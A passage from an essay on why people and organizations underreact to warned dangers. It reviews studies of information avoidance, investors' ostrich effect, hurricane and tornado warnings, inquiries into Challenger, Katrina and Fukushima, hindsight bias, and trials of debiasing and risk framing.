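The list of six biases helps describe mistakes, but it doesn't show what caused any particular one. A lapsed policy could reflect amnesia, but the owner might also have been optimistic, copied her neighbors or wanted the money for something else. Gallagher's pattern also looks like amnesia, but it could partly come from people who moved in after the flood and had nothing to forget. Meyer told Wharton Magazine that excessive optimism was the most fundamental of the six but that their importance varies by situation. To test the list, researchers would need cases in which two of the biases predict different behavior.

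### Choosing not to know

The homeowners Kunreuther studied may never have thought about insurance, but some people know where they could learn about a danger and choose not to. This is information avoidance, or declining free and useful information because it might be unpleasant.

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder whose symptoms usually begin in middle age. A person with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a blood test can show whether they have. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and had not taken the test when they joined a long-term study. Fewer than 10% of them took it over about ten years.

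Doctors examined the participants regularly and recorded how likely each was to have the disease. The participants separately estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Among untested people whose signs made the doctors at least 99% sure they had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

People who were unsure whether they carried the gene planned as if they did not. After adjusting for age and other characteristics, Oster and her colleagues found that people who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who knew they did not. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who knew they were healthy, even if their symptoms suggested at least a 90% chance of the disease.

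Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory of comforting beliefs. An untested woman can go on believing she is healthy, but a positive test would end that belief. As her symptoms get worse, she stands to lose more by planning for the wrong future, so she has more reason to take the test. People with more signs of the disease were indeed more likely to be tested, often to confirm what they already suspected.

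Part of the gap may exist simply because the doctors did not tell participants what they had concluded. A man might notice that he is clumsier without knowing that a specialist would recognize the disease at once. He would then be uninformed rather than wishful, although he could still have asked for the test.

Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, offer another explanation. The disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. They cite research in which patients judged other people's abilities accurately but overrated their own, and a study in which half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. They also point out that Oster and colleagues found that denial of any risk was most common among people with the clearest symptoms. The theory of comforting beliefs predicts the opposite, because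 denial does those people the most harm.

Many of the participants didn't have the gene, however, so brain damage can't explain their reluctance to take the test. Their reluctance is better evidence of information avoidance, but even they had some reason to decline. The disease has no cure, so a positive result would help them plan but not save them. Someone who refuses to look at a flood map, in contrast, gives up a chance to prevent damage.

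### Investors who look away

In 2009 Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi reported that people check their investments less often when the stock market has fallen, a pattern they called the ostrich effect. They used daily login counts from Sweden's public pension system and from Vanguard, an American investment company. At Vanguard, a 1% rise in the market was associated with about 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, compared with a daily average of 417,000.

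Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, followed individual Vanguard accounts through 2007 and 2008 and found that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. Investors logged in far more often than they traded, which suggests they were not checking prices only in order to trade. Those who held only bonds logged in more when stocks were down, as one would expect if people look when they hope to feel good. The people who looked away most in 2007 also tended to do so in 2008.

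The effect is modest, since investors still made most of their usual logins after the market fell. Sicherman and colleagues also mention a smaller study by Gherzi and colleagues (2014) with mixed results. Looking away may even help investors, since those who did it most traded less in falling markets and may have avoided selling in a panic.

An investor who doesn't log in may be avoiding news, or she may already know the news and not want to think about it. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these explanations by studying customers of a British stockbroker. The customers logged in more often when a stock they had recently bought was up than when it was down. Those who logged in on a Saturday were also more likely to return on Sunday if the stock had gained on Friday, although the market was closed and there was nothing new to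 see.

In one experiment, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues emailed investors the recent performance of one of their own stocks and offered to pay them to answer questions about it. People were about 21% more likely to accept if the stock had gained. In a second experiment, doubling the payment had less influence than whether the stock was up or down. In a third, offering some investors extra information about the stock made little difference.

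If people respond to danger in this way, some of those who ignore a letter about flood risk may already know about the risk, and a clearer letter would not help much. But a homeowner could be more willing to look than an investor who avoids looking at a loss, because the homeowner still has time to act, while the investor has already suffered the loss.

### Financiers who bought at the top

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people concluded that bankers had known American house prices would crash and had kept selling mortgage investments anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), which Bénabou cited, by looking at the bankers' own homes. Bankers who expected a crash would have had good reason to be careful with their own houses, even if they were willing to sell clients investments they expected to fail.

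Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 people, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitization, the business of packaging loans into investments. They used public records to find out what homes these people had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law.

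If the financiers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more. Their housing investments should have done better than those of the other groups, and they should have spent cautiously relative to their incomes, knowing that the large bonuses would end.

Cheng and colleagues found little evidence of any of this. The financiers bought more second homes and moved into more expensive houses during the boom, particularly in Southern California, where the bubble was larger. Prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170% between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 40%. The financiers' housing portfolios did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. The financiers were also quicker to sell homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

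This is good evidence against the idea that these managers generally expected a broad crash. It is weaker evidence of what they thought about the riskiest mortgages, since they didn't borrow that way themselves. Some may also have protected themselves by betting against housing stocks, which would not appear in the property records.

Cheng and colleagues don't establish why the financiers were wrong. Their pay depended on the boom, which may have biased them towards believing it would last. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose such a career, or years of rising prices may have convinced the financiers that prices would go on rising. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. The financiers' losses therefore don't show that they underreacted to a danger they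 should have seen.

### Warnings and false alarms

A hurricane warning gives people a day or two to leave, so researchers can study who left and who stayed. Earl Baker (1991) reviewed surveys taken after a dozen American hurricanes, and Shih-Kai Huang, Michael Lindell and Carla Prater (2016) combined 49 later studies. People were more likely to leave if officials told them to, if they lived in a high-risk area or a mobile home, or if they expected serious harm to themselves. Experience of an earlier hurricane had no consistent effect on whether people left.

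Some people stay because they cannot leave. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, pollsters interviewed survivors in Houston's shelters. About a third of those who had not left before the storm said the main reason was that they had no car or other way to leave. Reasons given afterwards are unreliable, though, since people may choose the one that sounds best.

The residents of Kerr County who opposed sirens feared that false alarms would teach people to ignore them. Tornado warnings offer a good test because about three quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties in areas with different shares of false alarms, allowing for the strength of each tornado and other factors. Where the share was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference), tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people than expected. However, the false alarms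 may not have caused the extra deaths, because places where tornadoes are hard to detect might have more of both.

Surveys conflict on whether people exposed to more false alarms are less likely to act on warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action after a warning. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and found no such relationship. In their survey, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

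Both teams found that people's beliefs about how often warnings are false had little to do with the actual rate. This weakens the idea that people keep count of false alarms and lose trust in warnings as a result. Even without keeping count, though, someone who has gone to the basement for nothing may still be slower to go next time.

The cost-loss rule can justify spending half an hour in the basement even if most warnings are false. But any one house's chance of harm is much lower than one in four, because even a real tornado misses most houses in the warned area.

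### The claim that 80% of people freeze or deny

Articles about disasters often claim that most people respond with denial. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by a group campaigning to pause AI development, states that about 80% of people show signs of "normalcy bias" in disasters, such as failing to shelter from a tornado or ignoring official warnings. The page cites no study for this figure. It quotes a popular article saying that survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the World Trade Center, and that about 1,000 people shut down their computers first.

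These details don't support the figure of 80%. A person who shuts down a computer before leaving has delayed, but hasn't denied that anything is wrong. Federal investigators later found that more than 99% of the people below the floors the planes hit got out.

The number may come indirectly from a 1951 paper by the psychiatrist James Tyhurst, who wrote that about three quarters of people in a sudden disaster are stunned and bewildered. If so, its meaning has changed, because Tyhurst was describing people's state of mind during the disaster, not whether they had believed a warning.

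No single percentage could be right for every disaster. Baker found that about nine in ten residents left some high-risk coastal areas when officials forcefully ordered them out, but far fewer left places where the danger was lower or the order less clear. It is best not to repeat the 80% figure unless someone can produce a study that supports it.

### Driving instead of flying

People can also overreact to a danger. Gigerenzer estimated that avoiding planes after September 11 caused about 1,500 road deaths, roughly six times the number of victims aboard the four hijacked planes. He compared fatal crashes in each of the following 12 months with the average for the same month in the previous five years.

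People who stopped flying in the autumn of 2001 could reasonably have feared more attacks. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan (2003) calculated that a disaster on the scale of September 11 would have to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving, even on rural interstate highways, which are among the safest roads. Few people can have expected that, so those who drove to be safer were probably making a mistake.

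It is less certain how many of the deaths this mistake caused. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found little sign that Americans as a whole were driving more than usual. Fatal crashes had increased mainly in the Northeast, along with citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, which suggests that stress made people near the attacks drive worse. Alejandro López-Rousseau found that after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for a while but did not drive more or die more often on the roads.

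## Inquiries into disasters that had been warned of

Insurance records can show that a family dropped its flood policy, but seldom why. Investigators of large disasters can often learn more, because they can read old memos and question people under oath. They have left long records of three disasters that experts had warned about: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

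### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, hot gas burned through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. All seven people aboard died. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against it on a conference call with NASA. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident published much of their testimony.

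The forecast for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had blown past some of them. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts afterwards, found blackened grease between the rings. He argued that cold rubber is too stiff to seal quickly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F.

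Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so the cold didn't seem to explain the damage. Asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. NASA officials later explained that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later the company recommended launching.

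Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its rocket was ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. He said he noticed the reversal only several days later. No engineer could honestly have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the fatal flight, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

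The engineers had evidence that this launch was more dangerous than usual. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that the data were inconclusive but showed "things going in the wrong direction". Suppose a day's delay would cost $1 million and losing the shuttle and its crew would cost $2 billion. By the cost-loss rule, waiting for a warmer day was worthwhile if the cold raised the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 2,000.

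People could disagree about how much risk the cold added. Feynman reported that NASA managers put the usual chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the cold made a disaster ten times as likely, someone who believed the managers should still have launched, because the risk would have been only about 1 in 10,000, but someone who believed the engineers would have faced a risk of about 1 in 10 and should have waited.

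NASA and Thiokol also had better evidence in their files than anyone used that night. Managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the full comparison answers the objection about the flight at 75°F.

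Waiting for a warmer day would have caused little disruption. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, thought Thiokol was proposing a general rule against launching below 53°F, and said that such a rule might prevent a launch until April. The managers therefore seem to have weighed the consequences of a permanent rule, when they could have postponed this launch and argued about the rule later.

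### Pressure, or a habit of accepting damage

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It also described "unrelenting pressure" to keep up with the flight schedule, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Many people took this to mean that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research with that view but gave it up after about a year of studying the records. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) argues that the managers made a mistake while following NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers repeatedly found O-ring damage, treated it as a sign of danger, analyzed it and then classified it as an acceptable risk. If the next flight succeeded, it became a precedent for accepting damage again. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

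For example, in one leak test, technicians blew compressed air between the O-rings to check that they sealed. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the commission that they had known the test could contribute to the damage.

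Feynman compared this way of making decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return made the next flight seem less risky. Vaughan objects that engineers relied on calculations and tests as well as luck. But the safe returns were weak evidence of safety, since even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed 38% of the time.

Vaughan's argument is strongest on the meaning of NASA's paperwork. The commission was shocked that Mulloy had waived a formal "launch constraint" before six flights in a row. Vaughan found that at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that an item had received an extra review. She also found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the charts for other shuttle parts, and learned that the engineers who opposed the launch had prepared many of the earlier risk assessments. Top officials saw little of the detail, because day-long arguments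 at the lowest level had been condensed to two pages and ten minutes by the final review. Four of the most senior officials told the commission they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections.

Vaughan's account fits some of the engineers less well. Boisjoly complained to her that it made the engineers "sound like puppets". In July 1985, he had warned Lund in a memo that a joint failure would be a catastrophe. Vaughan replies that "catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which doesn't read like a formality. His colleague Robert Ebeling testified that he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors until it fixed the problem, though he had not told the right people.

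*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the NASA center that managed the boosters, goes further in defending the managers. It argues that they had studied the joint carefully, that many successful test firings had reassured them, and that investigators "tended to read history backwards". But it also records that two of the center's own engineers called the design "completely unacceptable" in 1979.

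The two explanations overlap, since Vaughan agrees that tight budgets and schedules shaped what people at NASA considered normal. They differ over whether the managers believed the launch was safe. Like the mortgage financiers who bought houses before the 2008 crash, the managers may have sincerely believed what suited them. Testimony can't settle this, because after the accident every manager had a reason to say he had thought the launch was safe.

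*The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), the patient-safety website PSNet's summary of Vaughan's book, likens the normalization of deviance to status-quo bias. Status-quo bias explains part of it, since carrying on was the default, but the status quo was also changing as people at NASA came to regard more and more damage as normal.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hardly anyone disputed the danger to New Orleans. In 2004, federal, state and local officials rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded the city. Emergency planners had sought federal money to plan for such a storm since 1999. The Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that the exercise had foreshadowed most of the real storm's effects, but the resulting plans were still incomplete when Katrina struck in August 2005. Slides prepared at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had projected that Katrina could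 be worse than Pam.

The House Select Committee found that all levels of government had recognized the danger of a catastrophic hurricane before Katrina, so denial is a poor explanation for what went wrong. The conclusion of the committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, adds that everyone involved had been trying their best. The obstacles were mostly money, time and uncertainty about who should act. Officials from the president down mainly reacted to events, according to *House Report Slams Katrina Disaster Preparation*, an Associated Press story in The New York Sun. Federal agencies largely waited for the state and the city to ask for specific help, so people who had lost their phones and offices in the storm had to show that they needed it.

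Some useful precautions before Hurricane Katrina would have been cheap. Planners knew that roughly 100,000 New Orleans residents had no car, and the city could have arranged buses and drivers in advance. At a hearing in 2006, Senator Joseph Lieberman said that FEMA had canceled follow-up planning sessions over a travel shortfall of less than $15,000. Stronger levees would have cost far more. The federal government spent about $14 billion on the city's flood defenses after the storm.

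The planners behind Pam were wrong about some important details. They expected water to flow over the levees, but several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the top. They also expected more than 60,000 deaths, whereas Katrina killed about 1,400 people, partly because most residents left in time. The buses would still have been worth arranging, because a precaution that costs little enough can be justified even when the predicted harm is 40 times too high.

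### Fukushima

Experts disagreed more about the danger at Fukushima. In 2002, a Japanese government panel said an earthquake causing a very large tsunami could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, a deep fault zone off the northeast coast. The panel put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. The Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the electric company TEPCO, was prepared for waves of about 6 meters. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake nearby could send a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters into the plant.

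Historical records contained no such earthquake off Fukushima itself, and TEPCO's managers doubted the panel's reasoning. They asked a society of civil engineers to study the question and kept the plant running in the meantime. In practice, the people who feared a tsunami had to show that one could happen there before the company would pay for protection. In 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a regulatory panel that a tsunami in the year 869 had reached far inland along that coast, but the company did not strengthen the plant. The civil engineers had not finished their study when a tsunami of about 14 meters struck in March 2011. It flooded the plant's backup power equipment, and three reactors melted down.

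A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build, so one begun in 2008 would probably have been finished too late. Watertight doors and spare power equipment on higher ground would have been cheaper and quicker. At the Tokai nuclear plant, farther south, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after local officials revised their tsunami estimates. The tsunami there was higher than the old wall, but two of the three backup generators kept working.

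An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that TEPCO and its regulators should have foreseen and prevented the Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, finding that they could have made the buildings watertight. A higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it thought the government's 2002 earthquake assessment was too uncertain to show that the executives should have foreseen the accident.

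Under the cost-loss rule, the decision depends on how likely the tsunami was, not on whether the assessment was reliable enough to believe. Even if the panel had only one chance in ten of being right, the 30-year risk would have been 0.6%. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the accident's cost at more than 20 trillion yen. A precaution costing 50 billion yen that prevented such a loss would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.25%. Nobody knew in 2008 what the loss would be, but Chernobyl had already shown that a nuclear accident could be ruinously expensive.

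### The first weeks of COVID-19

A wrong forecast and a failure to prepare are separate errors, and either can happen without the other. In his essay *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020), Scott Alexander recalls that on February 20, 2020, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases a month later. The count did pass 200,000, which was a poor result for the forecasters, though events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen.

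Alexander argues that the worse mistake was to treat the lack of proof that a pandemic was coming as a reason not to prepare. In his view, even a 3% chance justified ordering masks and checking whether the tests worked. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2025 that February 2020 had been a "lost month", even though by the end of that month the government's advisers were working with a worst case of several hundred thousand deaths. Ministers could reasonably have doubted this worst case and still prepared for it.

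### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Members of an inquiry already know that the disaster happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) tested how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told that a different outcome had occurred also rated that outcome as more likely than the first group did. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but it still influenced their estimates.

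Hindsight can also change whether a precaution seems necessary. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people to judge a city's decision about whether to pay for a precaution against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged it beforehand thought the risk justified the precaution. Others were told that the city had declined to pay and that a flood had followed, and more than half of them called the city negligent.

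Hindsight can also affect which evidence an inquiry collects. Fifteen working engineers took part in the Challenger conference. According to Vaughan, the commission called the seven who had opposed the launch to testify, but none of those who had favored it. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching. This may well be true, since those who agreed with the managers had no need to speak. But without their testimony, the engineers look more united against the launch than they may have seemed that night.

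Vaughan's corrections also need checking. She criticizes the commission for reporting that the engineer Leon Ray called the joint design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written that making *no change* to it was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes him correctly, and the difference is slight, since Ray was asking for a redesign.

### Precautions against disasters that didn't happen

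In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine influenza that scientists thought resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The virus had infected about 200 others at the base. President Gerald Ford announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the campaign in December because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that there was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

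Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978) reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign for the government and found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%. The influenza pandemic of 1968 killed roughly 100,000 Americans, so even a 2% chance of another like it meant 2,000 deaths on average. Preparing was therefore reasonable, although the pandemic never came. But officials treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision, when they could have stored it until a second outbreak appeared. Waiting would have avoided the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome linked to the vaccine, but if the virus had spread quickly, many people might have been vaccinated too late.

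It is harder to say whether the year 2000 computer problem was a false alarm. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could treat 2000 as 1900. American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion finding and fixing these faults, and little went wrong on January 1. Many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

But a quiet New Year was almost no evidence about how serious the danger had been. The more effective a precaution is, the less a good outcome shows about whether it was needed. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the faults would cause widespread failures without repairs, and that the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing them. She should have expected a quiet day with 95% probability if the danger was real and 100% if it wasn't, so seeing one should lower her estimate of the danger only from 50% to 49%.

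The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending on the Y2K bug was unnecessary, partly because countries that had done little also had few serious failures. However, some of those countries relied less on old computers, and they could use corrected software that others had paid for. Some faults were also missed. In the English city of Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. This shows that the danger was real, but not that removing it was worth $100 billion.

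NASA's critics faced the same difficulty before 1986. Vaughan notes that the press often criticized the agency for delaying launches, and that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. Nobody knows whether any of those delays prevented an accident.

### Counting only the warnings that came true

Inquiries can show how people reasoned at the time, for example that TEPCO's managers chose to wait for another study. But they can't show how often ignored warnings prove right, because no one holds an inquiry into a warning when the disaster doesn't happen.

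Inquiries into disasters can't show how often ignored warnings are right, because they leave out the warnings that no disaster followed. Suppose ten disasters each followed an ignored warning. If organizations had ignored 20 such warnings in total, half were right, but if they had ignored 10,000, only one in 1,000 was. The ten inquiry reports could be identical in both cases. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same danger category as the booster joint, and no commission has investigated warnings about the parts that worked. Comparisons of a new danger, such as AI, with Challenger or Fukushima have the same problem.

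A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how her theory reached policymakers after the accident. The theory has better support than a story fitted to one disaster, because she published it seven years before Columbia broke up. But NASA flew 87 successful missions between the two accidents, and the theory doesn't predict how often accepting small faults leads to disaster.

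One remedy is to study organizations that rarely fail. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which she calls her "negative case" because the system mostly gets things right (Vaughan 2024). Another is to record warnings when people give them and later check all of them, including those that were not followed by a disaster. Delaying the Challenger launch would have been worthwhile at the assumed costs even if only one in 1,000 such warnings proved right.

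## Trials of ways to reduce underreaction

A remedy can make people prepare more without making them better at judging danger. Suppose flood insurance is worth buying when the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 1%, and two uninsured neighbors face chances of 3% and 0.1%. A frightening leaflet that persuades both to buy corrects the first neighbor's mistake but leads the second to make one. A remedy that improved their judgment would lead only the first to buy. Most trials measure only whether people prepare more, or say they will, so their results can't show whether people got better at judging danger.

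### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, repeated the 1979 death penalty experiment with new instructions. They asked one group to be as fair and unbiased as possible when judging the two studies. They asked another to check, at each step, whether they would have given the same rating if the study had come out the other way. A third group got no extra instructions. Asking for fairness did little, but people who considered the opposite were much less biased toward the study they agreed with. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, in which people tested impressions of someone's personality.

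Someone told to "be fair" may think he already is, while the other instruction gives him something to do. The man in the earlier example read only the alarming studies of a dam carefully, and was left with five reassuring studies and three alarming ones. If he asks whether he would have noticed the same flaws in a reassuring study, he will have to reread the reassuring studies too. He will then throw out two of them, leaving three on each side.

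Lord and colleagues measured judgments made during the experiment, so their results don't show that the habit lasts. Later tests have mostly concerned anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number one has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that car experts relied less on a suggested price for a used car after listing reasons why it might be wrong. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a weaker result. People who had seen a supplier's high past score put their chance of using it again at 74% on average, compared with 68% if they had also considered the opposite. The difference, about 0.3 standard deviations, would not be significant under the usual two-sided test. Some other ratings of the supplier hardly changed.

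The method may also work only because people who consider two opposing answers split the difference, a possibility described in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* A resident who puts her flood risk at 2% and then considers 18% might settle on 10%. This helps if the true risk is 8%, but not if her first estimate was right.

### Training and incentives

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online course in which people answer three trick questions, learn why they went wrong and write down the lesson. The course raised their scores on a test of reflective thinking, but they took the test soon afterwards, and it used puzzles rather than questions about danger.

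*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* reports a trial with 154 Hungarian students. Two groups had three hours of training, each on a different set of biases, and a third had none. Four weeks later, the training had helped only with problems that involved statistical principles, such as the unreliability of small samples.

The most relevant trial used a disguised version of the Challenger launch decision. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias, either before or after they worked on a business case about whether to enter a car in a race despite a history of engine failures. Those who trained first were less likely to choose to race. The course timetable determined who trained first, so assignment wasn't random, and the decision put no lives at risk. But the students didn't know that the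 case was a test, so the training seems to have carried over to a new problem without a reminder.

Incentives for accuracy are less promising. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger prizes helped only where effort could produce better evidence. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* points out that most people making everyday decisions don't know the best method.

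### A yearly risk over thirty years

If a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. People may ignore the yearly figure but worry about the 30-year figure, even though both describe the same risk.

In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether drivers respond more to the risk of a crash when it is stated for a lifetime of driving instead of a single trip. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million killed someone and one in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, the chance of death was about 1% and the chance of disabling injury about 33%. They randomly assigned 79 people to see either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear seat belts more,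 while 10% of the single-trip group expected to change their use. A law requiring belts or air bags had the support of 78% of the lifetime group and 54% of the single-trip group.

The figures alone don't account for this result, because the researchers also told the lifetime group that belts were important and the other group that they were unnecessary. They measured only what people expected to do, although some later writers have said the study showed that more people wore belts.

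Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, ran a better trial, randomly assigning 285 people to eight groups. Some saw or heard messages saying that one driver in three would be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving, while others saw a seat belt message without those odds, a film about drunk driving, or nothing. A month later, 31% of the group with the heaviest exposure to the lifetime message reported wearing belts more often than before, compared with 6% of those who had received no message. The researchers also observed actual belt use, which rose sharply over the month, but they couldn't attribute the rise to any particular message. They suspected that the experiment itself, or their way of observing people, had caused it.

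Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, asked 331 people how much they would pay to insure an imaginary house with a 1% yearly chance of $75,000 in flood damage. One group read the yearly chance of a flood, and another read the chance over 30 years. A third group read the 30-year chance along with facts about how many Americans live near the coast and a reminder of a severe hurricane season. A fourth had a brief lesson in statistics. Compared with the group that had the lesson, people who read only the 30-year chance offered about $11 a month more, and those who also read about the coast and the hurricanes offered about $21 a month more. Only this last group offered clearly more than the people who read the yearly chance.

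That version raised participants' concern more than it improved their accuracy. They already knew the risk to the house, and the number of people living on other coasts doesn't change that risk.

In experiments with real payments, Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther found that stating the risk over a longer period still encouraged people to insure when they made repeated decisions and saw the results. Chicago Booth's *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?* notes a limit to this method: a yearly risk of 0.1% becomes only about 1% over ten years, which may still be too small to get attention. The suggested alternative is to say that there is an 18% chance of a flood in 200 years, which is correct but covers a much longer period than homeowners need to plan for.

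The right period for judging a risk depends on how long the precaution lasts. If flood-proofing a house costs $10,000 once, lasts 30 years and would prevent $75,000 in damage, the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 13%. The work is worth doing because that is less than the 26% chance of a flood over 30 years. For an insurance policy that costs $1,000 a year, the owner should use the yearly chance instead. The premium is 1.3% of the loss, while the yearly risk is 1%, so over 30 years she would pay $30,000 to cover an average of $22,500 in damage. If she compares one year's premium with the 30-year risk, she will think the policy is a bargain.

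People who promote the method can also miscalculate the risk. *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events* (Kunreuther and Meyer, 2020) suggests replacing a 1-in-100 yearly chance with a "greater than 1-in-4 chance" over 25 years, but the correct figure is 22%.

### From answers to purchases

Bradt's participants weren't spending their own money, and those in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments were insuring against losses in a game. To learn whether a message makes homeowners buy flood insurance, researchers would need to send it to some of them at random and compare later sales between those who were sent it and those who weren't.

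A health insurance trial of this kind shows how small the effects can be. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing health insurance enrollment among uninsured Americans*, the government randomly assigned 811,795 people who had opened an account but not chosen a plan to receive one of eight letters or no letter. The letters, which used prompts such as pledges and pictures, increased enrollment by about 7%, or 1,924 people, which is one extra enrollment for roughly every 400 letters. That may well justify the postage, but most people who received a letter still did not enroll.

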